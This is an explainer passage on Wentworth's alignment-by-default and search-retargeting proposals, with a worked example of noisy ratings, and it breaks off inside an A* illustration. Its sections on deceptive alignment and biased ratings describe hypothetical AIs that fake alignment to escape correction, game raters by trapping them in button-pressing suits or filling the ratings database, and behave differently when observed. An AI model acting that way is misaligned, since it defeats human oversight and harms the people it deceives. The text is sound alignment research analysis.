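# Alignment by default and retargeting the search: two AI alignment strategies that rely on natural abstractions

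## What the two strategies propose and the terms they use

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Alignment by default and retargeting the search are two proposed solutions, at least for one system at a time. Both come from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who mainly studies abstraction, or how a mind gets by with a few summary facts about a world with too many particles to track. Both start from his natural abstraction hypothesis, the hypothesis that a wide variety of minds trained or evolved in the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. This matters for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on enough data about the world probably ends up with something close to the human concept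 of a tree, and it may also end up with something close to the human concept of what people value. The strategies differ in how that second concept comes to steer the system.

Alignment by default relies on ordinary training. Developers first train a network to predict data, and the network forms a concept of human values because the concept helps it predict people. They then train it further on some measure of what people want, such as human ratings. Any such measure is a proxy, meaning an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The network already has a concept that predicts the proxy fairly well, and using that concept directly may be the easiest way to score highly. If the network learns to do so, the finished system pursues human values even though nobody located the concept or wrote it down. Wentworth proposed this in *Alignment By Default* (2020) and gave the whole path about a 10%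 chance of working.

In retargeting the search, engineers set the AI's goal directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth supposes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has become very good. He also supposes that the network contains a general-purpose search, which takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it. Engineers find this search and the network's internal concept for the alignment target, which is whatever the AI ought to pursue. They then rewire the search or set its input so that it plans for that target. Wentworth's candidate targets include human values, the user's intention, imitation of humans, and corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction from the people in charge).

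Alignment by default relies on training happening to select the right concept, while retargeting relies on people finding a search process inside the network and pointing it at a concept they chose. Alignment by default needs neither advanced interpretability nor a search process, but Wentworth admits that nobody could be sure it had worked. Retargeting doesn't depend on ratings to choose the goal, but engineers must be able to read the network well enough to find both the search process and the concept and change how they connect. The 2020 post on alignment by default already had an aside close to retargeting, which suggested that if interpretability tools could find human values inside a trained network, alignment would be more or less solved. Wentworth doubted that it would be so simple, partly because nobody knew what kind of object to look for.

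### Two stages of training

Pretraining is the stage in which the network learns to predict data. For a language model, the training software has the network guess the next word in a passage, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody labels concepts such as "tree" or "promise" for the network, but predicting human-written text well requires some internal representation of the things people write about.

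Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. In 2020 Wentworth used more general terms (an "unsupervised" learner followed by a supervised or reinforcement learner), but in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he treats alignment by fine-tuning or RLHF as the same thing as alignment by default. The order of the stages matters to his argument because, if pretraining has already built the concept, feedback only has to pick it out, which should take much less data than building it from nothing.

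### Concepts as directions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, so researchers can look for a direction in that space along which the points move when, say, a picture contains a tree. Write $h$ for the activations and $v$ for the direction. The reading

$$v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_dh_d$$

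is then high for pictures with trees and low for pictures without. A single neuron that responds to trees is the special case in which every entry of $v$ except one is zero. Researchers can also intervene by adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ while the network runs. This is one form of activation steering, which covers any change to a network's behaviour made by adding to or overwriting its activations.

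A concept that a network holds in this form has what Wentworth calls a simple embedding, which means it is easy to point to. He contrasts this with a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about trees, but pointing to "tree" inside it would require a long specification of which arrangements of molecules count. The same is true of a molecule-level simulation of people and their values. A system can therefore predict well without making a concept available as a goal. Either training has to be able to pick the concept out or engineers have to be able to find it, and a simple embedding helps with both.

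By 2023 Wentworth was warier about which parts of a network to treat as concepts. In that year's plan post, he argued that researchers picked neurons and directions as units because they are easy to measure, and that the network may not divide up its information that way. He saw polysemanticity, the common finding that one unit responds to several unrelated things, as a symptom of choosing the wrong units.

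### Natural abstraction

Different networks trained on different data seem to end up with simple embeddings of "tree". Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant far away and drops the information that noise wipes out. The exact position of each molecule in an oak has some effect on an observer across the field, but the random motion of the air in between swamps it. Information about a few large-scale features of the oak still reaches the observer. A system with limited capacity that has to predict distant things does well to keep that information and discard the rest.

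Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) makes the idea more exact with the example of a box of gas. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so the uncertainty grows exponentially with the number of collisions. An observer who starts with even a tiny error soon has no useful information about individual molecules. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. After a short time the best possible prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula for how velocities spread across the molecules, which depends only on the energy (or equivalently the temperature), the particle count and the volume. A human and a superintelligence would both arrive at that summary, because the physics of the gas destroyed all the other information either could have used. Much of Wentworth's work in 2023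 and 2024 tried to extend this reasoning beyond gases using natural latents, which are variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can recover from each part.

In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth separated the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of mind converge on similar abstractions, these are mostly the abstractions that humans use, and they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance. The first claim could be true and the second false, since networks might agree closely with one another on concepts that people do not share.

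Wentworth's case for expecting convergence rests partly on how children learn words. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example supplies at most one bit of information, so a learner with no prior preference among those ways would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples. Babies must therefore already have strong expectations about which groupings words refer to. Natural abstraction would explain these expectations, but so would something particular to human brains, in which case a neural network might not share them.

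### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted from it once they optimize hard for it. A reader of *The Plan − 2023 Version* gave the example of school grades as a proxy for job performance. When students simply study, their grades somewhat predict who will be good at the job. When there is enough pressure to get good grades, students find other ways to raise them, including cheating and rote memorization, and grades become much less predictive.

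Wentworth adds a qualification that matters for how good a network's concept of human values has to be. Small errors in a proxy are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Let $U$ be what someone really wants and $P$ the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $x$ is the best option according to $P$ and $y$ is the best according to $U$, then

$$U(x) \ge P(x) - \epsilon \ge P(y) - \epsilon \ge U(y) - 2\epsilon,$$

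so optimizing the proxy costs at most $2\epsilon$. Trouble comes when there is some region where the proxy fails altogether, as grades do among cheats, because hard optimization tends to head straight for that region. On this account an AI's concept of values could be somewhat inexact and still serve as a goal. It could not afford to be badly wrong about situations that a powerful planner might bring about.

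### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers divide training failures into failures of outer alignment and failures of inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective or target that matches what people want. A school that rewards grades when it wants competence has an outer alignment problem. Inner alignment means making the goal that a trained system pursues match its training objective. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching the mail room, which is next to the lift in every training building. The robot may learn to go to lifts instead. It would then score perfectly in training but go to the wrong place in a building where the mail room is elsewhere, even though the objective was fine.

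The inner problem is more serious if the trained system is itself an optimizer. Training searches over possible weights for ones that score well, and the network it finds might in turn search over possible plans, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. *Searching for Search* (2022) describes optimizers as systems that search according to an explicit internal objective, with the caveat that researchers have very little idea which algorithms neural networks learn. Such an objective is dangerous if it is the wrong one, but engineers could in principle overwrite it, and retargeting relies on this possibility. Wentworth claims that setting the objective directly would eliminate the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem would remain, because someone would still have to choose the target.

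Alignment by default has no separate step for outer or inner alignment. Wentworth and Ben Pace, a commenter on the 2020 post, disagreed about which problem was more likely to make the strategy fail. Wentworth thought it was outer alignment, because developers can measure only certain things and so select for systems that do well on those things. Pace was more worried about mesa-optimizers that behave well until they are powerful enough to stop doing so.

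### The main texts

*Alignment By Default* dates from August 2020. Wentworth's first yearly statement of his research plan, *The Plan* (2021), had two substantive steps: clear up basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. The retargeting post followed in August 2022. It confused enough readers that on 15 August Wentworth published *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) to explain what he meant by search. By *The Plan 2022 Update* (December 2022), he no longer insisted on human values as the target and believed that experiments would have to show which targets an AI's internal language can express. In the 2023 plan, researchers look through an AI's concepts for a good target and then retarget the search. The December 2025 update keeps that plan. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey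 of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on this.

### Four assumptions to test

The two strategies rest on four assumptions, and evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. Concepts converge: separately trained networks come to hold roughly the same concepts as one another and as people. Both strategies need this.
2. A value-like concept is among them. It might be human values or some other usable target, such as the user's intention, and the network has to hold it in a form that training or engineers can point to. Both strategies need this too.
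3. Training picks that concept as the system's goal, in preference to the proxy or to anything else that earns good ratings. Only alignment by default needs this.
4. Trained models contain a retargetable search, one whose goal engineers can replace while the rest keeps working. Only retargeting needs this.

The first two could hold without either strategy succeeding, because the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns concepts and does not cover motives. Two chess players can see the board in the same terms, such as material and king safety, and still want opposite results.

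## The argument that alignment could happen by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth thought there was a small but real chance of getting an aligned AI if research carried on as it was, with more data, more computing power and researchers keeping whatever designs seemed to work. His argument depends on two uncertain steps. First, pretraining has to give the network a simple embedding of human values, which he thought about 70% likely. Then fine-tuning has to make the system pursue that concept, which he thought 10–20% likely if the embedding exists.

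### Why a network might have a concept of values

A molecule-level simulation of people contains their values, but those values aren't easy to locate. Wentworth concluded that any model that predicts the human world well enough contains human values, regardless of how it represents that world, and that the difficulty is finding them.

A commenter pointed out that a model could be good enough at nuclear physics to design a fusion reactor while containing nothing about people, and Wentworth agreed. So the argument applies to systems that learn to predict people, as language models do, but not to a dangerous system trained only on physics and engineering.

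Trained networks represent at least some concepts in a form that is much easier to use. Wentworth's evidence that "tree" has a simple embedding came from image-generating networks, in which a single neuron or a direction across a few neurons corresponded to trees.

Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural abstraction, because evolution put them together from whatever happened to help people's ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replied that trees are just as messy inside, but the concept "tree" still works because it summarizes whatever about one tree is relevant to other trees far away. He granted that a tree is an object while values are a property of an object, so he compared values to a tree's branching pattern. Each tree branches somewhat at random, but the distribution of branch lengths, numbers and angles within a species is fairly simple and stable, and a large part of what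 makes the species recognizable. A network's summary of "human" might include values in the same way that its summary of a tree species includes how the species branches.

The evidence about values is much weaker than the evidence about trees. Wentworth had seen networks with a tree neuron but none with a values neuron. He based his 70% estimate mostly on how often networks had turned out to have simple embeddings of other complicated things. His main doubt was about how properties of natural abstractions behave. He also acknowledged that natural abstraction might be the wrong way to think about the subject, but he thought there would still be a reasonable chance of simple embeddings of values in that case. He later said he was much more confident about the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than about values themselves.

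### Why bad data might help

A system that fits its ratings perfectly learns the proxy rather than what people value. Wentworth suggested that the data might be too noisy for the system to fit the ratings that closely. Suppose raters give so many careless answers that the ratings fit "what people value" about as well as they fit "what these raters approve of". Then the ratings alone don't determine which of the two the system learns. But the system already has a concept of human values from pretraining, and it can score well by using, in Wentworth's words, "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy". With luck, training never provides enough evidence that modelling the raters would score slightly better.

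The data therefore have to be good enough to pick out values from the network's other concepts, but too poor to distinguish values from the rating process. Wentworth called this a window and warned that it might not exist. He expected most training objectives to miss it, because they are so far from human values that even a little data would be enough to distinguish the two. He hoped developers would try various objectives, keep the systems that seemed to do roughly what they wanted, and eventually find an objective that worked.

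That assumes nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way. The proxy problem also returns when developers choose which systems to keep. If they keep whatever looks good, they will sometimes keep a system that only looks good, and alignment by default includes no way to catch this. Wentworth thought this was the most likely way for the strategy to fail, whether or not the system deceived anyone on purpose.

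### A worked example of the window

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a window could open and close. Raters give each of the system's actions a thumbs up or thumbs down. The system might learn to pursue any of three concepts: what people value, what the rating process approves of, or what sounds pleasant.

The shortest instruction that picks out "what sounds pleasant" from inside the pretrained network is 15 bits long, enough to pick one item out of about 33,000. The shortest instruction for values is 20 bits long, enough to pick one out of about a million. The rating process needs 60 bits, because the instruction has to cover who the raters are, what they see and which mistakes they make.

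The rating process determines the correct label for each action, and then random noise flips a fraction $e$ of the labels. Labels based on values differ from the correct labels in 2% of cases, and labels based on pleasantness differ in 12%.

Take a case where some concept disagrees with the rating process. The actual label follows the rating process with probability $1-e$, and the concept then loses $\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}$ bits relative to it for having predicted the wrong label. With probability $e$ the noise has flipped the label, and the concept gains the same amount. The average loss per disagreement is

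$$K = (1-e)\log_2\frac{1-e}{e} - e\log_2\frac{1-e}{e} = (1-2e)\log_2\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

At 10% noise, $K = 0.8 \times \log_2 9 \approx 2.54$ bits. At 40% noise it is only $0.2 \times \log_2 1.5 \approx 0.117$ bits, since a label that is wrong almost half the time is weak evidence for anything. After $n$ examples, a concept with pointing cost $k$ that disagrees with the rating process on a fraction $d$ of cases has an expected total cost of

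$$k + n\,d\,K,$$

and the concept with the lowest total is the best explanation of the ratings so far.

Pleasantness leads at the start because it is the cheapest to point to. Values begin 5 bits behind but have a net advantage of $0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10$ disagreements per example, so at 10% noise they take the lead after

$$n = \frac{20-15}{0.10 \times 2.54} \approx 20$$

examples. The rating process begins 40 bits behind values and gains on them only in the 2% of cases where the two disagree, so it takes over after

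$$n = \frac{60-20}{0.02 \times 2.54} \approx 790.$$

| Label noise | Bits per disagreement | Values take the lead | Rating process takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.54 | about 20 examples | about 790 examples |
| 40% | 0.117 | about 430 examples | about 17,100 examples |

At 200 examples and 10% noise, for instance, the totals are about 30 bits for values, 60 for the rating process and 76 for pleasantness. By 1,000 examples, the total for values has risen to about 71 bits, while the total for the rating process is still 60.

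Noise stretches both ends of the window by the same factor, so it doesn't create the window on its own here, and the upper limit is always 40 times the lower one. The window depends more on how much harder it is to point to the rating process than to values. If pointing to the rating process took 22 bits instead of 60, values would lose their lead at about 40 examples, and at 20 bits or fewer they would never lead. The window also vanishes if values disagree with the raters on more than about 10.7% of cases, because the rating process then overtakes values before values overtake pleasantness.

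Actual training differs from this calculation because it adjusts weights gradually and doesn't measure description lengths. In reinforcement learning, the system also produces the actions that people rate, so it can drift towards actions that get high ratings without having good results. If this raised the rate of such mismatches from 2% to 4%, training would begin to favour the rating process as the target after about 390 examples instead of 790.

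### From one aligned AI to its successors

Multiplying Wentworth's two estimates gives

$$0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.07 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.14,$$

or 7–14%. His overall figure of about 10% falls in the middle of that range. These are one researcher's judgements, and no data stand behind the second one in particular. For the long run he gave "maybe half that", or about 5%.

The long run is harder because people will go on building more powerful AIs after the first aligned one. They need either a method reliable enough to use every time, or one aligned AI of roughly human ability or better that can work out how to align the next. Wentworth thought alignment by default was far too unreliable to use every time, so the strategy depends on the second option. That worried him because nobody would know for sure that the AI was aligned before trusting it to align its successors, and a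 test that could establish this for sure would already be most of a solution to alignment.

He still saw an advantage if the strategy did work. Suppose an AI has a basically correct but rough concept of human values and pursues it. When it designs a successor, the best thing it can do by its own lights is to give the successor a more precise concept of the same values and make it pursue them. An AI that pursues human approval has a different incentive. It does well by getting approval for things people don't really want, so it would want a successor that is even better at winning approval, which includes being better at deception. In the first case errors shrink from one generation to the next, and in the second they grow. (Wentworth had in mind a successor that takes over the AI's own inputs and outputs, so that the successor's future approval counts as the AI's own.)

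For these reasons, Wentworth thought alignment by default might work better in the long run than two better-known families of proposals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people want from how they behave, usually as a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. Wentworth doubted that human values take that form, so he thought even a perfect result would only approximate them. HCH builds an AI that imitates a person who can hand off questions to many copies of themselves. He thought it would be, at best, as well aligned as a person running an enormous bureaucracy.

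The commenter Wei Dai was less sure that a rough concept of values would improve itself. Working out what someone values may involve clearing up that person's confusions, which takes philosophical reasoning, so the AI would also have to learn good philosophy from pretraining. Wentworth thought an AI could answer some philosophical questions about values without doing philosophy the way people do. But he agreed that a high chance of long-term success would probably require people to understand those questions themselves.

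### How many ratings the concept saves

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, reviewed the argument and recast it as a claim about sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose an AI receives a constant stream of observations but only an occasional label. Learning a complicated rule for the labels from scratch would take many labels, but a few will be enough if the rule is simple to state in terms of what the AI has already learned from its observations. Kosoy was confident that someone could make this claim rigorous, and the claim doesn't depend on the AI being a neural network.

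In the worked example, a usable concept of values from pretraining reduces the number of examples needed for values to beat pleasantness from about 7,900 to about 20, at 10% noise. Without that concept, specifying values would take 2,015 bits instead of 20.

Kosoy objected that even with fewer labels, the system still needs some data about values and some assumption about how the data relate to values, and this assumption can be wrong in all the usual ways. She thought Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in other people's proposals than in his own. She argued that IRL with the right mathematical form for values would, in the best case, find the true values. Wentworth agreed, and said he had meant only the versions of IRL that learn a utility function.

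They disagreed more about malign hypotheses. A learner that weighs many hypotheses about its data might include one that describes an agent with aims of its own. Such a hypothesis could predict well for a long time, gain influence over the learner's decisions, and then make a false prediction when it matters. Wentworth answered that each false prediction reduces the hypothesis's influence, so it ends up with none unless something in the outside world rewards it. Kosoy replied that it might only need to use its influence once, on something irreversible such as getting the AI to rewrite itself. Her reply seems right as far as it goes, because a hypothesis could do its damage before it loses its influence.

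### Other concepts that fit the ratings

Chris Leong, another commenter, thought too many other concepts would compete with the concept of human values. A system that predicts people well will also have concepts of what people *say* about values, probably several, since different groups say different things. Ratings are also something people say, so one of these concepts is likely to match them better than the concept of human values does. Having more of these concepts makes such a match more likely.

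Suppose the worked example also includes one such concept, "what people like these raters call good", which takes 25 bits to specify, 5 more than values, and disagrees with the rating process on 0.5% of cases. At 10% noise, it overtakes values after about 130 examples. Without it, values would have stayed ahead until about 790 examples.

Wentworth accepted the objection. He said it was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis held, and that it was the main reason for his 10–20% estimate. Leong suggested temporarily removing the concepts that are based on what people say, so that values would face less competition, but he didn't expect this to work. Wentworth's partial defence was his belief that natural abstractions are sparse, with few concepts lying very close to any given one, though he had not yet written up an argument for this. Sparsity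 helps only if the ratings come close to values. He expected some concept to do with signalling to fit a proxy as crude as "things people say are ethical on Twitter" better than values would.

Donald Hobson worried that a neuron that seems to track human values might instead track some mixture of things that correlate with them in the training data, such as dopamine in people's brains, the curve of their lips when they smile, presses of the reward button and perhaps money in their bank accounts. He wrote that optimizing hard enough for such a neuron would produce the equivalent of a universe covered in tiny smiley faces. He suspected that even the tree neuron might respond to anything green.

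Wentworth pointed out that the tree example came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. If the first network did not distinguish trees from green things, the second would soon use that mistake to detect its images. Hobson answered that the network as a whole must then represent what trees look like, but the single neuron researchers had picked out might not. Wentworth conceded that the embedding might be less simple than it looked. This matters quite a lot for the strategy because values are easy to use only if their embedding is simple.

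They also argued about whether a concept with fuzzy edges can be exact enough to serve as a goal. Logs, saplings and petrified trees are all borderline trees. Wentworth compared "tree" to a bell-shaped cluster of data points. Some points lie between clusters, but with enough data one can still estimate each cluster's centre and spread as precisely as one likes. Hobson replied that this works for bell curves but not for every shape. If points are spread evenly over an L, there are two ways to cut it into two rectangles, and no amount of data will show which is right. He predicted that if researchers found the tree neuron in two differently trained networks and showed both the same borderline cases, the networks would often disagree about how tree-like each case was.

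### Deceptive alignment

Wentworth thought natural abstraction made inner alignment easier. An inner alignment failure often means that training rewards some goal $X$ but the system learns to pursue a rough approximation of it. If $X$ is a natural abstraction, the system should already have an accurate concept of $X$ from pretraining, and so have little reason to use a rough one. The usual example of this kind of failure is evolution, which rewarded reproductive success but produced people who want other things. Wentworth argued that evolution was different because a human has only about 30,000 genes, each with a fairly simple function, which he thought was nowhere near enough to encode a concept of reproductive success.

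Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimizer, said that this dealt with only one kind of failure. In another, deceptive alignment, the system understands $X$ but pursues something else. It behaves as though it wanted $X$ because otherwise training would change it, and it expects a better chance to pursue its own goal later. Hubinger thought good concepts made this more likely. If the network learns about $X$ during pretraining, as part of its picture of the world, training still has to connect this knowledge to the system's behaviour. It could do so by making $X$ the goal. It could also produce a system with some other goal that works out that satisfying $X$ is useful for now, which Hubinger thought was arguably among the simplest ways to make the connection.

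Wentworth mostly agreed, but he didn't think deception was an inner alignment problem, since any system that works for approval has a reason to deceive, even if it contains no inner optimizer. He proposed a test. Imagine that instead of training a system first and using it later, one could find the best possible settings for all its parameters before every single action. If the problem would still arise, he wanted to call it a failure of outer alignment. Hubinger objected that his paper's definition had nothing to do with when training happens, and that a system which kept learning while in use could still be deceptive. In the end he accepted that whether the best possible policy is aligned,

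$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, is a question about outer alignment.

None of this helps alignment by default much. Wentworth said that optimizing everything before each action would be too demanding to do in practice, so real systems will still come from a training process that stops somewhere short of $\pi^*$. However deception is classified, ratings can't reveal it while it is working. In the worked example, a deceptive system could give exactly the same answers as the rating process, so no disagreements would count against it. The outcome would then depend on which goals are easiest to produce through training. *Reward Function Design* similarly argues that an AI can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that it will end up avoiding only getting caught.

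### Systematic errors in the ratings

The 2020 argument can use the random noise that careless raters leave, but if raters all make the same mistake, a network can learn it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this objection in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Human raters make predictable errors, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those errors and correctly expects high scores where people mistakenly give them. If an AI learns this concept perfectly and maximizes it, Yudkowsky wrote, "that kills" the raters. Collecting more ratings only helps the AI learn the errors better. Yudkowsky is also more pessimistic than Wentworth about an AI's concepts, which he expects to be utterly alien.

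Eli Tyre, who was reading through the list, didn't see why a reward that was a little off in a predictable direction had to be lethal, and he discussed the question with Wentworth in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Wentworth objected to "a little off", because people's ratings are often wildly wrong about what they want, even in everyday life. For example, someone may spend 95% of a day at a theme park standing in line, but the lines make up perhaps 30% of what they remember. He also recalled that a long commute hurts people's happiness far more than they expect, while the death of a loved one or a crippling injury usually does less long-term harm than they expect.

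Wentworth thought an AI would very likely learn a human-like concept of happiness from pretraining, without labels, but he didn't think it would aim to make people happy. Whenever the actions that get high ratings during training aren't the ones that make people happy, a system that aims for ratings gets more reward, so training pushes the AI to aim for its concept of the rating process. Once in use, it pursues the same goal with far more effort and ability. If its concept of the rating process is about how certain snapshots of the world would look to a judge, it makes those snapshots look good and may do anything with the rest of the world. If the concept refers to the actual raters, it might lock them into suits that press the thumbs-up button for them. It could also fill the ratings database with thumbs-up.

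Tyre objected that developers would surely punish an AI for putting raters in suits, at least in simulation. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate picture of its training would treat simulated and real raters differently. Trapping simulated people gets a bad rating from the real people watching, so the AI doesn't do it, and training reinforces this reasoning. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead the AI to trap the real raters, because then the ratings will be excellent. The AI doesn't need to plan ahead or mean to deceive anyone for this to happen.

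Tyre's better reply was that early in training, an AI has no detailed picture of the rating process, and a simple lesson such as "don't hurt people" is easier to learn. Perhaps some of that lesson would survive later training. But he recognized that this would require the AI to generalize by the right amount. If it generalizes too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but see nothing wrong with using birch-handled ones. An AI that generalizes too much would learn the rating process that produced the lessons instead of the lessons themselves.

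Where an AI ends up between those extremes depends partly on how it makes decisions. Wentworth expected a generally intelligent AI to work mainly by planning towards goals, with fewer of the built-in urges that make up much of human motivation, so an early aversion to hurting people would have little influence. Tyre pointed out that GPT-4 was already quite general and looked to him more like a collection of overlapping heuristics. He also found some encouragement in human evolution, which failed to make people want reproductive success but somehow gave them a concept of social status and made them pursue it, even in careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved. He admitted that he might be treating status as evolution's target only because people ended up pursuing it.

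Yudkowsky claims only that people die if the AI ends up optimizing hard for ratings. Wentworth noted that alignment by default could still work if training on ratings happens to produce an AI that pursues something else. He attributed a view like this to Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, in which the AI would pursue what the raters had in mind instead of the ratings. This would be an inner alignment failure that benefited people. One reader of the dialogue found Turner's arguments convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, which first imitate people and then get feedback on individual actions, but not for AIs that go on learning and finding new strategies by themselves.

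Another reader questioned whether optimizing hard for a flawed proxy has to be ruinous. The proxy is $P = U + X$, where $U$ is what people really want and $X$ is the error. He and Drake Thomas had proved that selecting ever harder for $P$ can still make the expected value of $U$ grow without limit, for example if $U$ and $X$ are independent and extreme values of $U$ are easier to reach than extreme errors. He acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. It fails if an AI searches for situations that fool its raters, because the AI is then looking for large values of $X$ where $U$ is low.

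### The 2023 restatement

In the December 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth restated the case for alignment by default and his earlier estimate that it had roughly a 10% chance of working. He expected the natural abstraction part to "basically work", so that networks would have roughly human concepts of whatever people want, and training a network to pursue those things shouldn't, in principle, take much more work. He expected failure to come from rewarding networks in the obvious ways and fixing problems as they turned up, because of Yudkowsky's point about raters.

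Raters can even be wrong about themselves. Wentworth imagined someone who keeps saying they love an activity that makes them miserable. An AI arranges more of it, and they reward the AI because they believe they are getting what they want, so the training makes their life worse. They are unlikely to correct this because they don't know anything is wrong, and some people never notice this kind of mistake.

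This undercuts the part of the 2020 argument in which developers try one objective after another until something works. Developers only fix problems they notice, and Wentworth argued that if they missed one on the first ten attempts, they would probably miss it on the next ten. Human feedback makes this worse by rewarding a system for hiding its problems. He thought developers would be better off iterating on a model trained only to predict.

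Better-informed raters would help up to a point. Tyre asked about raters who knew everything, and Wentworth agreed that training would then no longer favour high ratings over happy people as the AI's goal. But the two would match perfectly in training, so something else, such as which concept was simpler, would determine which goal the AI learned, and the two could still differ after training. Tyre then suggested a more modest version, in which raters know everything the AI knows by reading its internals. Wentworth thought this might make the ratings safe to train on. But he said that with that much access to the AI's internals, training on ratings would be a silly way to set its goal, and people should retarget the search instead.

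## The proposal to retarget a model's internal search

Wentworth's case for setting an AI's goal directly began as a complaint about other alignment proposals. Many are elaborate training schemes, and their designers often add that the schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he asked what someone with such tools could do without the schemes. He proposed finding the part of the AI that makes plans and giving it a different goal.

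The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept for a suitable alignment target and that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI. Wentworth based the second assumption on the argument in the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimizer. Engineers would then find the concept and the search process, and make the concept the search's goal.

The last step depends on how the search receives its goal. If the search reads its goal from activations, engineers could overwrite those activations while the network runs, which would be a form of activation steering. If the goal is built into the weights, engineers would have to change the weights.

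The delivery robot described earlier learned to go to lifts because every mail room in training was next to one. Engineers who could read its planner would find "lift" where the goal is stored and replace it with "mail room". This would remove the mismatch between what training rewarded and what the robot pursues, which is why Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem remains, because someone still has to know that "mail room" is the right goal. Wentworth thought other proposals tended to move the hard part of alignment from one black box to another, whereas retargeting removes a hard part and leaves a simpler problem. He offered it as a baseline for thinking about what was left.

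### Wentworth's caveats

Wentworth expected that finding the target would be more like writing it in the AI's internal language than looking it up in a list of concepts. Researchers would have to find out by experiment which targets that language can express. They would probably also have to retarget the search regularly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. If they waited until the end of training, they might have a capable AI with the wrong goal before their first edit.

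He called those details relatively straightforward. He worried more that the strategy didn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because people would get no second attempt if they gave it a slightly wrong target. Ideally, an AI aimed at roughly the right target would still let people correct it.

With a weak AI, the problem is instead that learning may change the basic concepts in which the system describes the world (an "ontology shift"). A target written in the old concepts may then no longer refer to anything, so the AI has to be competent enough to translate it into the new ones. The strategy therefore seems best suited to moderately intelligent systems, which Wentworth thought was also true of most rival schemes.

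Either assumption could be false. Wentworth pointed out that if natural abstraction fails, interpretability may fail too, along with the other schemes that depend on interpretability. And if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, an AI without one may not be very dangerous. But an AI made entirely of specialized heuristics could still do a lot of harm in the areas those heuristics cover, and retargeting could not fix it.

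### What counts as a search

A general-purpose search can plan for any goal from a broad class, so someone can replace its goal and keep the rest. Wentworth illustrated this ability in people with Benito, whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Benito had done most of his tasks only once, so he can't have learned a separate method for each.

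The definition covers planning but not the other things a problem-solver does, such as gathering information and carrying out the plan. It also doesn't require the search to solve every possible problem, which would take an impractical amount of computation.

Many readers of the proposal imagined a search that generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones. Wentworth agreed that this is usually very inefficient, but he didn't think people plan that way. Someone who needs groceries first looks for a free slot in their calendar, because time is scarce, then picks the store closest to where they will be. They deal with a few constraints at a time and leave details such as the exact route for later, instead of listing complete shopping trips.

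### A search on a small grid

A* is a standard path-finding algorithm that takes its goal as an input. For example, it can search for a path on a 5×5 grid where each step moves one square up, down, left or right. The start S is at (0,0), and a wall fills the column $x=2$ except for a gap at $y=4$. One possible goal, A, is at (4,0), and another, B, is at (4,4).

```
y=4   .   .   .   .   B
y=3   .   .   #   .   .
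y=2   .   .   #   .   .
y=1   .   .   #   .   .
y=0   S   .   #   .   A
     x=0 x=1 x=2 x=3 x=4
```

For each square it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far, $g$, to an estimate $h$ of the steps remaining:

$$f = g + h.$$

It always explores the square with the lowest total next. If several squares tie, suppose it takes the one with the smallest $h$.

The estimate is a heuristic, and it comes from relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of the constraints to get an easier problem. If there were no wall, the shortest route from $(x,y)$ to a goal at $(x_G,y_G)$ would take

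$$h = |x_G - x| + |y_G - y|$$

steps. Putting the wall back can only make the route longer, so the estimate is never too high. This guarantees that the first route A* completes is a shortest one.

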